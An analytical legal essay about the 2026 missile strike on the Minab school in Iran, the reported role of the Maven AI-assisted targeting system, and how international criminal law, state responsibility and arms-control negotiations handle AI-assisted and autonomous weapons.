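On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The school stands beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building was once part of the base. According to Marta Bo's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Asser Institute, 2026), a wall separated the school from the base by 2016. Recent satellite pictures showed painted walls, play areas and sports fields.

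The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157 dead in the school strike, 123 of them children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Other counts range from 156 to 175. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only American forces fired in that war. The school was hit twice, and the second hit struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first, according to the activist site YAC News (2026, *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes*). The mission concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", so the strike was not a missed shot at the base.

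The American and Iranian governments disagree about whether the attackers knew they were aiming at a school. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, denied that US forces would deliberately target a school, Reuters (2026) reported. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the UN Human Rights Council that the strike was deliberate and no "miscalculation", according to The New Region.

The Pentagon has published almost nothing. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) described an early military finding that an American missile had hit the school because of a "targeting error". On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).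 In October Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials meant to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released the findings on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

### What the software did

American planners were using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and helps officers draw up target lists. According to press reports, it included Anthropic's AI model Claude. With Maven's help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Nobody disputes that officers used Maven in the campaign, but its part in the Minab strike is uncertain.

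The New York Times published the first account in March. According to Middle East Eye's summary, officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Drawing on the Times's reporting, Bo wrote that human error was the key factor and that the strike did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-based tools.

Bloomberg published a different account, based on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review and summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). According to this account, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day. Some officers trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars now took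 minutes, and the specialists who normally assess the danger to civilians never looked at the site. Allam's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026) had reported in March that in 2025 the Pentagon ended its programme for reducing civilian harm.

In both accounts, the mistake began with a record that nobody had corrected for about ten years. They differ on whether an officer took the bad record from a database or from a recommendation on a screen, which may matter a good deal in deciding who was at fault. In neither account did the software launch anything. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment, not the inquiry's. Minab was therefore a case of AI-assisted targeting with an ordinary cruise missile.

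### Where Iran could take the case

The ICC cannot currently investigate because the United States, Israel and Iran are not members and an American veto would stop any Security Council referral. Iran could still give the court jurisdiction over war crimes on its territory by making a declaration, as Ukraine did before it joined, and could backdate it to the start of the war. But a declaration would cover crimes by every side. The UN mission has accused Iranian security forces of crimes against humanity, including killings on a "staggering scale", so prosecutors could also examine the conduct of Iran's leaders. The victims cannot turn to the court partly because their own government has chosen not to accept its jurisdiction.

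The International Court of Justice needs American consent to hear a case against the United States, and Washington has withdrawn most of the consent it once gave. The United States ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, during Nicaragua's case against it. A 1955 friendship treaty with Iran also let either country take certain disputes to the court, but the United States announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2018. The Geneva Conventions, the main treaties protecting the victims of war, have no clause that sends disputes to the court.

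In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, arguing that the United States had consented to the court's jurisdiction through treaties then in force. The governments settled in 1996, before any judgment on the merits, and the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability. Today Iran's supporters could ask the UN General Assembly to request an advisory opinion, which would not need American consent but would not be binding.

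American courts can try American soldiers and have them arrested. The best guide to how they would handle an AI-assisted strike is the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. An American gunship killed 42 people after its crew mistook the hospital for a building held by the Taliban. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, reasoning that nobody had known they were attacking a hospital.

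Lawsuits for damages have done no better. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the United States and the companies that built the ship's Aegis air-defence system. A federal appeals court threw out the case in 1992 because American law bars claims arising from combat. That ruling would be a serious obstacle for any family in Minab that sued a software company.

Other countries' courts can try some war crimes wherever they happen, but they would need a suspect and the evidence. Even a country investigating its own officer may find too little to prosecute. In 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered an air strike near Kunduz on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. The strike killed dozens of civilians. German prosecutors closed the case the next year because Klein had believed, partly on an informant's word, that only insurgents were present.

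So far only the UN mission, a panel of three experts, has judged the strike. It drew on 73 interviews, satellite images, videos and an analysis of the munitions. It wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. In September it found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a strike on a sports complex in Lamerd. Its findings are not binding, as AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* points out, and a criminal conviction requires much stronger proof than "reasonable grounds". The State Department said it gave the report no credibility. But the mission's job includes preserving evidence, which a later prosecutor could use.

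### The same strike in a member state

Suppose the school had stood in Jordan, which belongs to the ICC, and every other fact were the same.

| Forum | School in Iran | School in Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| **ICC** | No jurisdiction, unless Iran makes a declaration or the Security Council refers the case | Jurisdiction over war crimes, including those by Americans |
| **International Court of Justice** | No American consent | No American consent |
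| **American courts** | Could try the soldiers; lawsuits by families would probably fail | The same |
| **Local courts** | Could try the crime but have no suspects | Could try the crime or pass suspects to the ICC |
| **UN inquiry** | Findings that bind nobody | The same, but ICC prosecutors could build on them |

Whether the ICC could judge the strike depends on where the school is, because the court has territorial jurisdiction over war crimes. This supports the view that existing law covers AI-assisted strikes, and no state would need to accept a new rule for the case to proceed.

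That jurisdiction did not lead to charges against any American in Afghanistan, which is an ICC member. In 2020 the court's judges authorised an investigation that covered alleged crimes there by American forces, and Washington imposed sanctions on the prosecutor. A new prosecutor set the American part aside in 2021, citing limited resources. In the Jordanian case, the court also could not proceed if the United States were genuinely investigating the same people for the same conduct. An unpublished inquiry that ended only in reprimands would give the United States weak grounds for objecting on that basis.

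Getting custody of a suspect might be harder than establishing jurisdiction. The United States has persuaded about a hundred governments, some of them ICC members, to promise not to hand Americans over to the court. If an officer did reach The Hague, the prosecutor would still face a problem unrelated to consent.

### Intent, knowledge and honest mistakes

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, prosecutors must normally prove intent and knowledge. A defendant intends a result if he means to cause it or knows that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have taken those words to require virtual certainty. Recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is not enough.

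For the crime of attacking civilians, the prosecutor would have to show that the officer meant to hit civilians or a civilian building. Showing that he meant to hit this particular building would not be enough if he thought it was a barracks. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses a defendant if it removes the required intent or knowledge, even if the mistake was unreasonable. An officer who really believed an absurdly old map would therefore have a defence.

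The crime of disproportionate attack covers people who were aiming at something military, but they must have known that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. An officer who thought the school was a military building expected few civilian deaths or none, so he did not have that knowledge. The charge would fit an officer who aimed at the base next door, knew about the classrooms and fired anyway.

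Bo thinks the facts of Minab may overcome these difficulties. A gross failure to verify a target, though not a crime in itself, can be evidence of "intent, knowledge, or recklessness". She finds it hard to argue that the strike's planners did not at least consciously accept the risk of hitting civilians.

Her argument would do better in some courts than in others. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient when it convicted General Stanislav Galić of attacking civilians during the siege of Sarajevo. At the ICC, consciously accepting a risk is probably not enough for a conviction. Officers may also have failed to look at a recent picture simply because they trusted the label. A careless person and a person who did not mind killing children might both skip the same check, so the prosecutor would need other evidence to tell them apart.

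Press reports cited by O'Connor mention "ignored warnings", which matter more for a criminal case than anything else reported so far. If someone told a planner before the strike that the building was a school, it becomes much harder to believe that the planner targeted it by mistake. The Pentagon's files presumably record what the warnings said and who received them.

The UN mission's choice of crime also reflects the difficulty of proving what people knew. In March 2026 the same mission found that Israel had intentionally attacked a civilian object when it bombed Tehran's Evin prison in 2025 (Al-Monitor, 2026). The planners of that attack almost certainly knew that Evin was a prison. For Minab, the UN statement quoted by AP refers to indiscriminate attacks, although EconoTimes quotes the mission as naming the crime of making a civilian object the object of attack. The difference would matter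 at the International Criminal Court because the Rome Statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack. Prosecutors would have to argue that the strike amounted to an attack on civilians, which again raises the question of what the planners knew.

### Where the chain of responsibility breaks

If Bloomberg's sources are right about how the school came to be on the list, several people contributed to the deaths, and each would have a different defence.

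| Person | What may have gone wrong | The likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst responsible for the database | Left an old label in place | Carelessness, long before anyone planned an attack |
| Engineer or officer who set up the software | Let old records through without a clear warning | Knew nothing about this school |
| Planner who accepted the recommendation | Did not check a recent image | Believed the building was military |
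| Commander who approved the list | Allowed too little time for each target | Relied on the planners |
| Missile crew | Fired at the coordinates supplied | Could not see what stood there |

Together these people had enough information to save the school, but criminal law doesn't attribute the combined knowledge of several people to one of them. Somebody may have stored a recent photograph in a system the planner could have searched, but if the planner never opened the photograph, he did not know what it showed. A prosecutor could argue that he deliberately avoided finding out, but would need evidence that he suspected something.

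This problem is older than AI. Klein relied on an informant, and the crew at Kunduz relied on a description passed over the radio. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that unchallenged false assumptions have often caused civilian deaths, and that AI can speed up such errors. Software adds another place where an assumption can go unchallenged, and it gives the planner a better excuse, because relying on an approved system looks more responsible than relying on a hunch.

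The evidence may also be worse because, as Bo notes, investigators often cannot reconstruct why an AI system made a recommendation. She suggests logs that record each decision and cannot be altered later. The Geneva text lost its traceability requirement in September 2026 and would not have covered a system like Maven anyway. Such platforms let planners choose their data and can flag outdated records, so an investigator could at least ask whether somebody had switched the flag off. Bo argues that feeding in old data would itself breach the duty to take precautions. That breach would mean the United States had violated international law, but it would not by itself make anyone a criminal.

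Suppose that one in every hundred buildings on a large campaign's target lists is wrong. A planner who approves one target is 99 per cent sure of being right, but a general who orders a thousand such strikes should expect about ten mistakes. If the errors are independent, the chance of making none is about 1 in 23,000. A prosecutor could say that the general was virtually certain the campaign would hit civilian buildings, which sounds like the standard in Article 30. The general would reply that he never directed an attack at any of them, and that lists drawn up by hand also contain mistakes. He would probably be acquitted of the crime of attacking civilians. The case against him would be stronger if he had known that the error rate was unusually high and had a safer method available, but it would still be closer to recklessness than to intent.

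### What commanders answer for

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be convicted of crimes he did not order if his forces committed them, he knew or should have known about them, and he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or have them punished. "Should have known" is easier to prove than the standard in Article 30, and it seems to fit a general who ignored complaints about faulty software.

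But the commander is liable only if somebody under his command committed a crime. If the planner honestly thought that the school was a barracks, there was no crime for the commander to prevent, however badly he supervised the planner. Software cannot commit a crime, so its error does not make him liable either. Over-reliance on software therefore gives the planner a defence and, by removing the underlying crime, protects the commander too.

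Civilian superiors such as a defence secretary have even more protection. Prosecutors must show that the superior knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly pointed to them. Ending a programme that reduced civilian deaths might be strong evidence of bad policy, but the decision comes long before any particular crime and does not refer to one.

Article 28 would work better after a first mistake. Suppose investigators told a commander that planners were approving recommendations without looking at them, and that one planner had continued to do so after seeing that a target was a clinic. That planner may have committed a crime, and a commander who left him in his post would be at serious legal risk. A prompt and honest investigation of the first strike therefore affects legal responsibility for the second. If the inquiry is not published, outsiders cannot tell what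 the commanders had learned.

### When the state is responsible but nobody is guilty

State responsibility avoids most of these problems. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaks one of its obligations, and nobody has to identify the guilty officer. A state is responsible for its armed forces even when soldiers exceed their orders, and the United States accepted a version of that rule in a 1907 treaty on land warfare. If compensation were owed for Minab, the same state would have to pay it whether an analyst, a planner or a piece of software made the crucial error.

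The claimant still has to show that the state broke a rule. Some military lawyers think that an attack on a civilian building is lawful if the attacker reasonably believed that it was military. The duty of precaution is a better basis for a claim. Amnesty International relied on it when it called the Minab strike a serious breach of humanitarian law. The school had been separate from the base for about ten years and looked like a school from above, so a proper check would very likely have identified it as a school.

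A similar claim has succeeded before. In June 1998, during the border war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, Eritrean aircraft bombed the neighbourhood around a school in the Ethiopian city of Mekele and killed dozens of civilians. A claims commission held Eritrea liable in 2004 for failing to take all feasible precautions. It did not have to find that the pilots meant to hit civilians or that any particular person was guilty. The commission had power over Eritrea only because both governments agreed to create it in their 2000 peace agreement.

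Iran and the United States could do the same at the end of their war. They already have a joint claims tribunal in The Hague, created in 1981 after the hostage crisis at the American embassy, but it deals with disputes from that period. A new tribunal would need Washington's agreement. The claim belongs to the state, so families depend on their government to bring it and pass on the money. If a permanent member of the Security Council loses and refuses to pay, the winner can do little about it.

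Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, thinks governments should also pay when nobody has broken the law. *War Torts* (2016) argued that autonomous weapons could commit serious violations without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and proposed borrowing from domestic tort law, which makes people pay for harm they cause without treating them as criminals. Her 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, extended the proposal so that states would compensate civilians for harm from lawful attacks as well as unlawful ones, because a family whose house has been destroyed needs help either way.

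Such a rule would remove the argument over what was feasible at Minab. The United States would owe compensation because its missile killed civilians, and its lawyers would have less reason to keep the inquiry secret. The rule would also give armed forces a financial reason to buy software that makes fewer mistakes. Lewis complained to O'Connor that they rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm. A critic could object that rich states would treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians, and that money might replace prosecution where it is deserved. The second objection is weaker because Crootof's scheme is meant to work alongside criminal trials.

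No government has to accept the scheme, though, and the states that would pay the most have the least reason to. They might find it easier to accept than a criminal court, because nobody goes to prison and paying does not require admitting a crime. The settlement over Flight 655 suggests that even hostile governments can sometimes agree on compensation.

### An attack that nobody ordered

The UN mission considered whether the war should have begun, as well as how it was fought. It said in March that the attacks on Iran ran counter to the UN Charter, according to Le Poidevin (2026). President Trump ordered that war, so it is clear who decided to use force. An autonomous system could make that much harder to determine.

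Suppose a country keeps 200 armed drones near its border, controlled by software authorized to launch them if it detects an incoming attack. One night the software mistakes a neighbour's military exercise for an invasion. The drones cross the border, bomb two airfields and kill 90 soldiers. The president is asleep, and no officer has ordered the strike.

The country would probably be responsible for the attack, since its army owned the drones and wrote the rules for launching them. Whether the attack was an act of aggression is more doubtful. Resolution 3314 lists bombing a neighbour's territory as an act of aggression, but lawyers disagree about whether force used by accident counts. In a 2003 case about attacks on shipping in the Gulf, the International Court of Justice asked whether Iran had specifically intended to harm American vessels, which gives some support to the view that aggression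 requires intent.

Governments have sometimes accepted that an attack was an accident. In March 2022 an Indian cruise missile landed in Pakistan without killing anyone. India blamed a malfunction and later dismissed three air force officers. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint inquiry, but did not retaliate. It would have been harder for Pakistan to show restraint if the missile had killed ninety soldiers.

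The facts fall much further short of the *crime of aggression*. The president slept through the attack and did not intend it. Article 28 does not make him liable, since no subordinate has committed a crime. If both countries had ratified the Kampala amendments, the ICC might have jurisdiction and still have nobody to convict.

Small changes in the story would alter that result. If aides woke the president after ten minutes, and he let the drones finish when he could have recalled them, he would have chosen to continue an attack he knew was unprovoked. A prosecutor could argue that he carried out the attack. If he had approved software that he knew would fire at ordinary exercises, the launch rules would begin to look like a plan for aggression. If he had only read a report that the software sometimes made mistakes, that would probably not be enough.

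In a more likely version, a person gives the order because software has supplied something false. *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, 2026) describes a report that an American intelligence analysis, written by a human, relied on false claims from an AI model. If such an analysis convinced a president that an invasion had started and he attacked in response, a prosecutor could easily prove that he ordered the war. But the prosecutor would also have to show that he knew the facts that made the attack unlawful, and a president who honestly believed that his country was already under attack would not have known them. Fabricated intelligence could therefore protect a leader who trusted it, just as the old label might protect a planner at Minab.

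A rule could avoid the problem by applying to the decision to let software launch an attack. If states banned software from starting an attack across a border, the president in the first story would have broken the rule when he approved the drones' instructions, months before they flew, and a court would only need to establish what he had signed. The text agreed in Geneva contains no such ban, because its rules on control are meant to uphold the law on how wars are fought, while the UN Charter governs the decision to start one.

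## How far one history can predict another

If governments treated aggression as a special case, its history is a poor guide to how they will treat weapons. Few other proposed crimes could lead to the trial of a serving prime minister for a decision about national defence. Since the 1990s, governments have also tried to write rules on blinding lasers, terrorism, banned weapons and environmental destruction, and some of those efforts succeeded quickly.

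### Lawyers who compared the two

Lawyers have rarely compared aggression with autonomous weapons. Bassiouni (2017), in *The History of Aggression in International Law*, did so in three pages and concluded that lawyers should give up on aggression. He had chaired the drafting committee at the Rome conference and spent decades campaigning for aggression to be treated as an international crime. By 2017 he thought that it was a crime only "in the minds of many", that wars between states had become rare, and that governments that sent troops abroad always found a legal excuse. He also expected states to use autonomous weapons and cyber attacks to achieve what they had once achieved by invading. He therefore argued that lawyers should develop a new concept linking these technologies to war crimes and crimes against humanity, so that policymakers and technical operators would answer for the harm.

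Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine five years later disproved his prediction that aggression of the old kind was unlikely to return. His advice to build on war crimes has held up better, since the ICC has issued warrants for war crimes in the Ukraine war but cannot issue any for aggression. But he did not say what the new concept would contain.

In 2021, a group of legal advisers convened by Liechtenstein and ten other ICC members instead kept the definition of aggression in Article 8 bis and concluded that it could cover a cyber operation whose effects resembled those of an armed attack. Both comparisons are about the content of the law. Evidence on whether governments would bargain over weapons as they did over aggression has to come from other negotiations.

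### Blinding lasers, 1995

Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding lasers at a Red Cross conference in 1986, while several armies were developing them. The ICRC then brought together experts to study the injuries, and the CCW's parties took up the proposal at their first review conference, in Vienna in 1995. The United States had its own laser programmes and had resisted a ban, but in September the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently. On 13 October the conference adopted a protocol banning them.

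The main difficulty in banning blinding lasers was that armies already depended on other lasers, such as range-finders, that can also damage eyes. Delegates solved this by banning only weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and by exempting accidental injuries caused by the legitimate use of other lasers. They set the threshold for the injury at sight worse than 20/200 on an eye chart, measured with both eyes.

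About 110 states have joined the protocol on blinding laser weapons, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, India and Israel. A Chinese company was offering a portable blinding laser at arms fairs in 1995, and China joined the protocol in 1998. The United States joined in 2009.

The ban on blinding lasers supports the hopeful reading better than the definition of aggression does, because a body that works by consensus adopted it and the great powers accepted it. But armies had hardly used blinding lasers, so they were giving up prototypes. According to Deen, autonomous weapons, particularly drones, are already spreading in the wars in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon and Iran and in several African civil wars. Many of those drones still have pilots, but generals who rely on a weapon in a current war will bargain much harder than those who gave up lasers.

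### The terrorism convention, since 1996

India proposed a comprehensive convention against terrorism in 1996, and a committee of the General Assembly began detailed work on a draft in 2000. Within about two years delegates had settled most of the articles, but they have never agreed on whom it should exempt. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation wanted to protect people fighting against foreign occupation. Western governments wanted to exempt the official actions of national armed forces, and their critics saw this exemption as a licence for state terrorism. The committee's coordinator offered compromise wording in 2007, but the committee last met in 2013 and the convention is still unfinished.

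The drafters of Resolution 3314 had faced much the same dispute about liberation struggles in 1974 and had dealt with it by writing an ambiguous clause. They were writing guidance for a political body, whereas a terrorism convention would oblige governments to prosecute or extradite suspects, so a judge would eventually have to decide whether a particular fighter was exempt. That difference probably explains why ambiguity worked for aggression but has not worked for terrorism.

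Governments agreed more easily on rules against terrorism when they did not try to define it. They adopted treaties against hijacking in 1970, hostage-taking in 1979, terrorist bombings in 1997 and nuclear terrorism in 2005, which together cover much of what terrorists do.

A similar approach to military AI would deal with one use at a time. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly demanded in December 2025 that humans keep control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. That demand didn't require a definition of an autonomous weapon. The resolution isn't binding, but a treaty could use the same method.

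### New war crimes, 2010 and 2017

The Kampala conference adopted a second set of amendments in June 2010, proposed by Belgium. The Rome Statute already made it a crime to use poison, poison gas and expanding bullets in wars between states, and the amendments extended those crimes to civil wars. In December 2017, at the session that activated the court's jurisdiction over aggression, the Assembly also made it a crime to use biological weapons, weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, and blinding lasers. Belgium had also proposed adding anti-personnel mines, which some ICC members still kept, but the Assembly left them out.

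Hardly anyone defended the weapons on the final lists, but members were still careful about jurisdiction. The resolution that adopted the 2010 amendment confirmed that the court could not try the new crimes if they were committed by nationals of a member that had not accepted the amendment, or on its territory, and it extended the same exemption to non-members. So the protection that the United States won for the crime of aggression also appears in an amendment about poison gas. If ICC members ever added a crime on autonomous weapons, they might exempt American and Russian soldiers in the same way, with little dispute.

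Ratification has also been slow. In July 2025 Al-Haq and other NGOs described the aggression amendments, with 49 ratifications, as the most widely ratified changes to the Rome Statute. So fewer than 49 of the court's 125 members had accepted the 2010 weapons amendment fifteen years after its adoption.

This weakens an argument that Japan made at the same session. *Statement by H.E. Ambassador MIKANAGI Tomohiro* (Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, 2025) cited the low number of ratifications of the aggression amendments, then 48, and urged caution about giving the court new tasks. But if a ban on poison gas in civil wars has done no better, a low number is poor evidence that governments object to a crime. The comparison also supports the NGOs' view that crowded legislative agendas keep the number low more than fear of judges does.

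### Ecocide, since 2024

Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed in September 2024 that the ICC should also try ecocide, the severe destruction of the environment. They used a definition that a panel of independent lawyers had published in 2021. It covers unlawful or wanton acts by someone who knows there is a "substantial likelihood" of severe damage that is either widespread or long-term. The proposal went to the Assembly's working group on amendments, and the members had not adopted it by the end of 2025.

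"Wanton" is the difficult word because judges would have to decide whether the expected damage was clearly excessive compared with the social and economic benefits. Governments usually make that judgment themselves when they license a mine or a dam. The accused could include company executives as well as officials, so some objections come from outside foreign and defence ministries.

The ICC usually requires the accused to have been virtually certain of the consequences, so an officer who fired on an AI recommendation that he knew was quite likely to be wrong would probably not be convicted. He could be convicted of a crime worded like ecocide, which requires less certainty. If the court's members reject that lower standard for polluters, they are unlikely to accept it for their own officers.

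### What the successful rules had in common

| Proposal | What it would punish or ban | What the objectors stood to lose | Court for the new rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blinding lasers** | A device | A few weapons in development | None until 2017, when the ICC's members made their use a crime | Adopted, and the great powers joined |
| **Terrorism convention** | Violent acts by people with political aims | Support for liberation movements, or protection for their own troops | National courts | Unfinished |
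| **ICC weapons amendments** | The use of devices that most states had already renounced | Almost nothing | The ICC, for members that accept | Adopted, with slow ratification |
| **Aggression amendments** | A leader's decision | Freedom to use force without the risk of prosecution | The ICC, with tight limits | Adopted, but no investigation has followed |
| **Ecocide** | Decisions by officials and executives | Control over profitable projects | The ICC | Under discussion |

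The two rules about devices passed most easily. One likely reason is that banning a device limits an army's equipment, while making a decision a crime could expose the people who instruct the diplomats to prosecution. Leah Calabro, an international lawyer quoted in Courthouse News' *ICC punts on shoring up 'crime of aggression' prosecution* (2025), said that prosecuting aggression would most likely mean prosecuting "someone high level in the government of a country".

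But both sets of devices also had little military value, so these cases alone cannot show which feature mattered. The landmine and cluster-munition treaties are a better test, since those weapons were useful to some armies. The main users stayed outside both treaties, and several members left when they felt threatened. Military value therefore looks more important than whether a rule covers a device or a decision. The 1993 chemical weapons ban is a partial exception. The United States and Russia held by far the largest stocks, and both agreed to destroy them under international inspection, though by then their generals had less use for the weapons.

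Weapons rules have not needed a court to succeed. Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995 and made the ban enforceable at the ICC only 22 years later, for members that accept the amendment. With aggression, they had to agree on the crime's definition and the court's role together, and each dispute made the other harder to settle. A role for the ICC would also put off the US government more now than it did at Kampala. Marco Rubio launched the campaign against the court in July 2026 by promising to dismantle it "brick by brick, if necessary", according to Just Security's *What does the Trump Administration Statement on Dismantling the ICC Really Mean?*.

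Agreement on autonomous weapons is made easier than it was on aggression by two facts. A rule would cover a device, and nobody in the Geneva talks is proposing a court. The weapons' military value makes agreement harder than it was on blinding lasers. These comparisons don't establish a general pattern in treaty-making, because there are only a handful of cases and each has several possible explanations.

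### Do the same states block both?

The table compares ten governments' positions on wider ICC power over aggression with their positions on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia oppose strong rules on both subjects, which fits the pessimistic reading, but the pattern across all ten governments is much less regular.

| State | Wider ICC power over aggression, 2025 | Autonomous weapons, autumn 2026 |
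|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Against, as an observer | Against a mandate to negotiate a treaty; prefers voluntary norms |
| **Russia** | Outside the ICC and disputes its legality | Against; says existing law is enough |
| **China** | Against, as an observer | For developing rules in the CCW by consensus; has not committed itself to a treaty |
| **United Kingdom** | Against; co-sponsored the counter-draft | For a new mandate in the CCW with broad support; did not ask for a treaty |
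| **France** | Against; co-sponsored the counter-draft | Ready to negotiate an instrument, but would accept less for the sake of consensus |
| **Japan** | Against; co-sponsored the counter-draft | For further talks in the CCW, leading to rules that everyone can accept |
| **Germany** | For; one of the five states that proposed it | For work in the CCW on "a meaningful instrument" |
| **Austria** | For | For a binding protocol, with negotiations at once |
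| **Brazil** | Doubtful; insisted on consensus | For a binding protocol |
| **New Zealand** | Against; co-sponsored the counter-draft | For a binding instrument |

The weapons positions come mainly from the United Nations transcript of the September meeting and Jurist's account of the November conference. On aggression, the American legal adviser told the ICC's members that his government had "even graver concerns" about the expansion than about the Kampala amendments, according to United States Mission to the United Nations' *United States Statement* (2025). China argued that the court should not try nationals of any state, even a member, that had not accepted the amendments. Russia objects to the court as a whole. In *Problems of legality of the International Criminal Court*, the Russian Foreign Ministry's law advisory board argues that the Rome Statute is not universal, since three permanent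 members of the Security Council are outside it.

Of the ten states, only the United States and Russia clearly oppose stronger rules on both aggression and autonomous and AI-assisted weapons, and only Austria has pressed hard for both. The United Kingdom, France and Japan opposed the wider aggression rules but have not opposed further work on weapons. Brazil and New Zealand want stronger rules on weapons but resisted them on aggression.

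The seven states that led the call for a weapons treaty in November are also split over harmonisation. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the 37 "friends" of harmonisation listed by the Assembly of States Parties, and Mexico spoke in favour of it. Brazil and New Zealand did not support it.

New Zealand gave a procedural reason. Its ambassador wanted "a consensus decision that supports the wider credibility of the Court", according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Special Session of the Assembly of States Parties*. The next day she said that the importance of holding leaders accountable for aggression could hardly be exaggerated. New Zealand usually fights abroad in coalitions led by larger allies, so its ministers may also have worried about being charged for joining an ally's war. They have less to fear from a treaty on autonomous and AI-assisted weapons,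 which New Zealand barely uses.

Brazil complained that supporters of the change "selectively turn a blind eye to certain acts of aggression", including in the Middle East. Its *Statement by Ambassador Sérgio França Danese* (Permanent Mission of Brazil to the UN, 2025) also warned against dividing the members while the court was under American sanctions. That warning was partly about timing, so Brazil could drop it if the pressure on the court eased.

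Trahan (2025) is less forgiving in *Crime of Aggression Negotiations Blocked by France, the United Kingdom, and Canada*, calling it "extraordinarily hypocritical" to support a tribunal for Ukraine while refusing the ICC the same power. She also says that opponents used up time by raising technical questions that had already been answered. She is a campaigner as well as a law professor, and the institute she convenes proposed much of the text that the opponents rejected. Her charge of hypocrisy fits France and Britain better than Brazil, which accused the supporters of being selective.

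Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland were all "friends" of harmonisation, yet all five left the landmine treaty. They fear invasion, so they want invaders to face trial and want to keep weapons that might stop an invasion. Their behaviour makes sense if governments judge each rule by how it would affect them. If so, the pessimists are right about motives but wrong to expect the same states to oppose every rule.

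The claim that the same states block rules on aggression and on autonomous weapons therefore holds where a single state can block a decision. In the CCW, American and Russian objections can stop a binding text even though Brazil and New Zealand support it. In a forum that votes, a weapons treaty could attract governments that resisted the change to the rules on aggression.

A country's position can also change within a year. The United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025, which it said risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The 2025 resolution passed by 167 votes to 5. The next American president takes office in January 2029, just after the Geneva experts' mandate runs out.

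### Differences that no other treaty removes

Weapons technology changes faster than the acts that count as aggression. Litvinov's 1933 list still covers the invasion of Ukraine, because crossing a border with an army is the same act it was then, whereas weapons software can change within weeks. In den Bosch told the September meeting that the experts had tried to describe autonomous weapons in a way that would "withstand the test of time", by describing what a weapon does without naming any technology. The exclusion for targets that a person has chosen may still become outdated. As software takes over more of the flight after that choice, armies could hand it more of the attack and remain within the exclusion. The law on aggression survived a delay of 36 years, but a weapons rule delayed that long could describe equipment that nobody uses.

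Autonomy in a weapon is much harder to see than an invasion. Everyone could see Russian columns entering Ukraine, and the General Assembly condemned the invasion within a week. But if two identical drones hit two identical trucks, one guided by a pilot and the other choosing its own target, the wreckage might look exactly the same. Only the software logs would show which drone chose its own target, and the army that launched the drones, or its contractor, would hold those logs. At Nuremberg the prosecutors had captured the German government's files. A court judging a drone strike would rarely have that advantage, although analysts can sometimes recover data from a drone that fails to explode. Brazil and Mexico both regretted in September that the experts had dropped or weakened language on traceability that would have helped with this problem.

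**Companies.** The crime of aggression covers people who control or direct a state, and judges in the later Nuremberg trials acquitted the directors of Krupp and IG Farben, two of Germany's largest industrial firms, of crimes against peace. That law barely reached private firms, but they are central to AI weapons because they write and update the software and may store the records. The ICC can try an engineer but not a company. Governments will also weigh the interests of their industries, as India did when it told the September meeting that rules should not impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technologies. Industry can also help make rules, as the chemical industry did when it worked with governments on the inspection rules in the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention.

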